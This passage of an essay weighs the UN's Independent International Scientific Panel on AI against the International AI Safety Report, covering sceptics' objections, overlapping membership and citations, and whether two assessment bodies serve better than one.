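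The surveys are the most useful part of the plan. Forty panel members can report that experts disagree, but they can only guess how many researchers hold each view. Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN AI panel existed, but the panel's mandate now includes documenting consensus and disagreement, and a large survey would give it better evidence than its members' impressions.

### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

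Sceptics doubt that any such body should exist. Soon after the Bletchley summit, *Forbes* published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation. The institute complains that the IPCC emphasises risks and plays down uncertainty and good news. It also repeats criticisms that pressure to conform sidelines sceptical scientists and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It fears that an AI panel could go on to approve new models before companies release them.

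In a later article for Fox News, the Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that letting government representatives shape the final reports "inherently politicizes" information that should be objective. Jessica Melugin, who directs the institute's technology centre, added in its *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that global regulation overemphasises risks and underestimates people's ability to adapt.

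The US government's objection is about authority. Bommasani recounts that Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States later voted against the UN panel's membership and withheld its support from the 2026 Safety Report.

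Supporters have a good answer to the charge of political drafting. Suleyman's *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* called for a panel that would be led by computer scientists instead of diplomats or political appointees and would make no policy proposals. Both of today's AI bodies largely work this way, and no government can edit their findings. Neither body can approve or ban a model, so neither has the control that Kratsios rejected. Their findings may lead to regulation, but they can also help its opponents. For instance, the UN AI panel reports that the tools governments and companies use to govern AI rarely come with any measurement of whether they work.

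The charge of pessimism is weaker, because most of the past temperature projections that researchers have checked against observations held up well. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite complaint, that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic, though criticism from both sides doesn't prove that the IPCC is right.

The sceptics' best point is about groupthink. The UN panel's 40 members recorded no disagreement in July 2026, and the Safety Report has printed no dissent since its interim edition. Replacing the two with one official body would make groupthink worse, although keeping both gives limited protection if the same people run them.

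### How far do the two bodies overlap?

Bengio narrowed the Safety Report to emerging risks, explaining that the UN panel would cover the broader questions. The panel's report does cover farming, children's rights and neglected languages, but it also describes general-purpose AI systems as "the main topic", and the Safety Report is about those same systems. Both reports discuss how fast the systems are improving, why tests of them are unreliable, and whether people can keep control of them.

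The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls itself "the first global scientific body on AI" and says that other assessments are limited by geography, by a focus on one sector or by a lack of continuity. Lack of continuity is a fair criticism of the Safety Report, whose mandate is uncertain, but the panel does not explain how it and the Safety Report should divide the work.

Besides Bengio, four of the panel's members contributed to the 2025 Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee. Some overlap between the two bodies is useful, and Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing advisers, experts and staff, but they did not suggest that one person should lead both.

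Only three of the panel's 386 references are to the Safety Report, and two of those are the same edition listed twice. But the Safety Report is the only source the panel gives for two of its central claims, that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill and that current governance tools are fragmented and insufficient. A diplomat who finds the same warning in both reports might think that two groups of scientists reached it separately, when one group had cited the other.

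The panel could easily improve this by checking the studies behind the Safety Report and citing them directly. It could also tell readers when it accepts the Safety Report's overall judgement without checking it.

### Do two bodies do better than one?

Carnegie wanted a separate report on advanced AI mainly for speed, but the Safety Report and the UN panel's report now both come out about once a year. If the Safety Report keeps appearing in February and the UN panel's report in May, an official who reads both will have evidence that is five months old on average. A mid-year update to the Safety Report would keep officials equally up to date and cost much less than a second body.

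Cross-checking is a better reason for having several bodies, provided they actually check. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a given kind of mistake. If they work independently, both will miss it about once in a hundred times. If the second body copies half of its findings from the first, both will miss it more than five times in a hundred. The UN panel copies far less than that overall, but it relies on the Safety Report most for claims about advanced AI, where mistakes could matter most.

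Having two bodies also lowers the risk of being left with none. The Safety Report could end if Britain stopped hosting it, and the General Assembly could end the UN panel, but the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. However, the United States opposed both bodies in the same month, February 2026. Both continued because neither needs American consent, and a single body with the same rules would also have survived.

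One argument for a single body is that it would reduce governments' workload. A ministry with two AI specialists now has to nominate people, comment on drafts and read the results for both bodies. Another argument is that experts are scarce. Ravindran is listed as a contributor to the February 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, and joined the UN panel the same month. Countries with fewer AI researchers than India may have only one or two people who could do either job.

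Having two reports also makes it easier to pick a convenient finding. A minister who wants to play down job losses can quote the Safety Report's October 2025 update, which said that employment figures had hardly changed. An opponent can quote the UN panel's finding that employment fell among young Americans in exposed occupations. Both can be true, because the first concerns workers in general and the second a small group, but readers would see that more easily if a single report printed them together. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts, though harmless for gathering evidence, can split the field when researchers are trying to form a consensus.

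A joint note after each pair of reports would deal with much of this. Two or three writers from each body could list the findings that differ and explain whether each difference comes from newer data, a different definition or a real disagreement. The note would take them a few weeks, and neither body would have to change its report.

Merging the bodies would save more work, but it would put the Safety Report under a mandate that governments may reopen from September 2027. If the report joined the UN panel and the Assembly then ended or weakened the panel, no yearly assessment would remain. Keeping two bodies therefore seems worth the duplication for now, though the case would be stronger if they had different leaders. Bengio could give up the UN post more easily than the Safety Report, because the panel's members could elect a replacement, whereas the Safety Report has no procedure for choosing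 a new chair.
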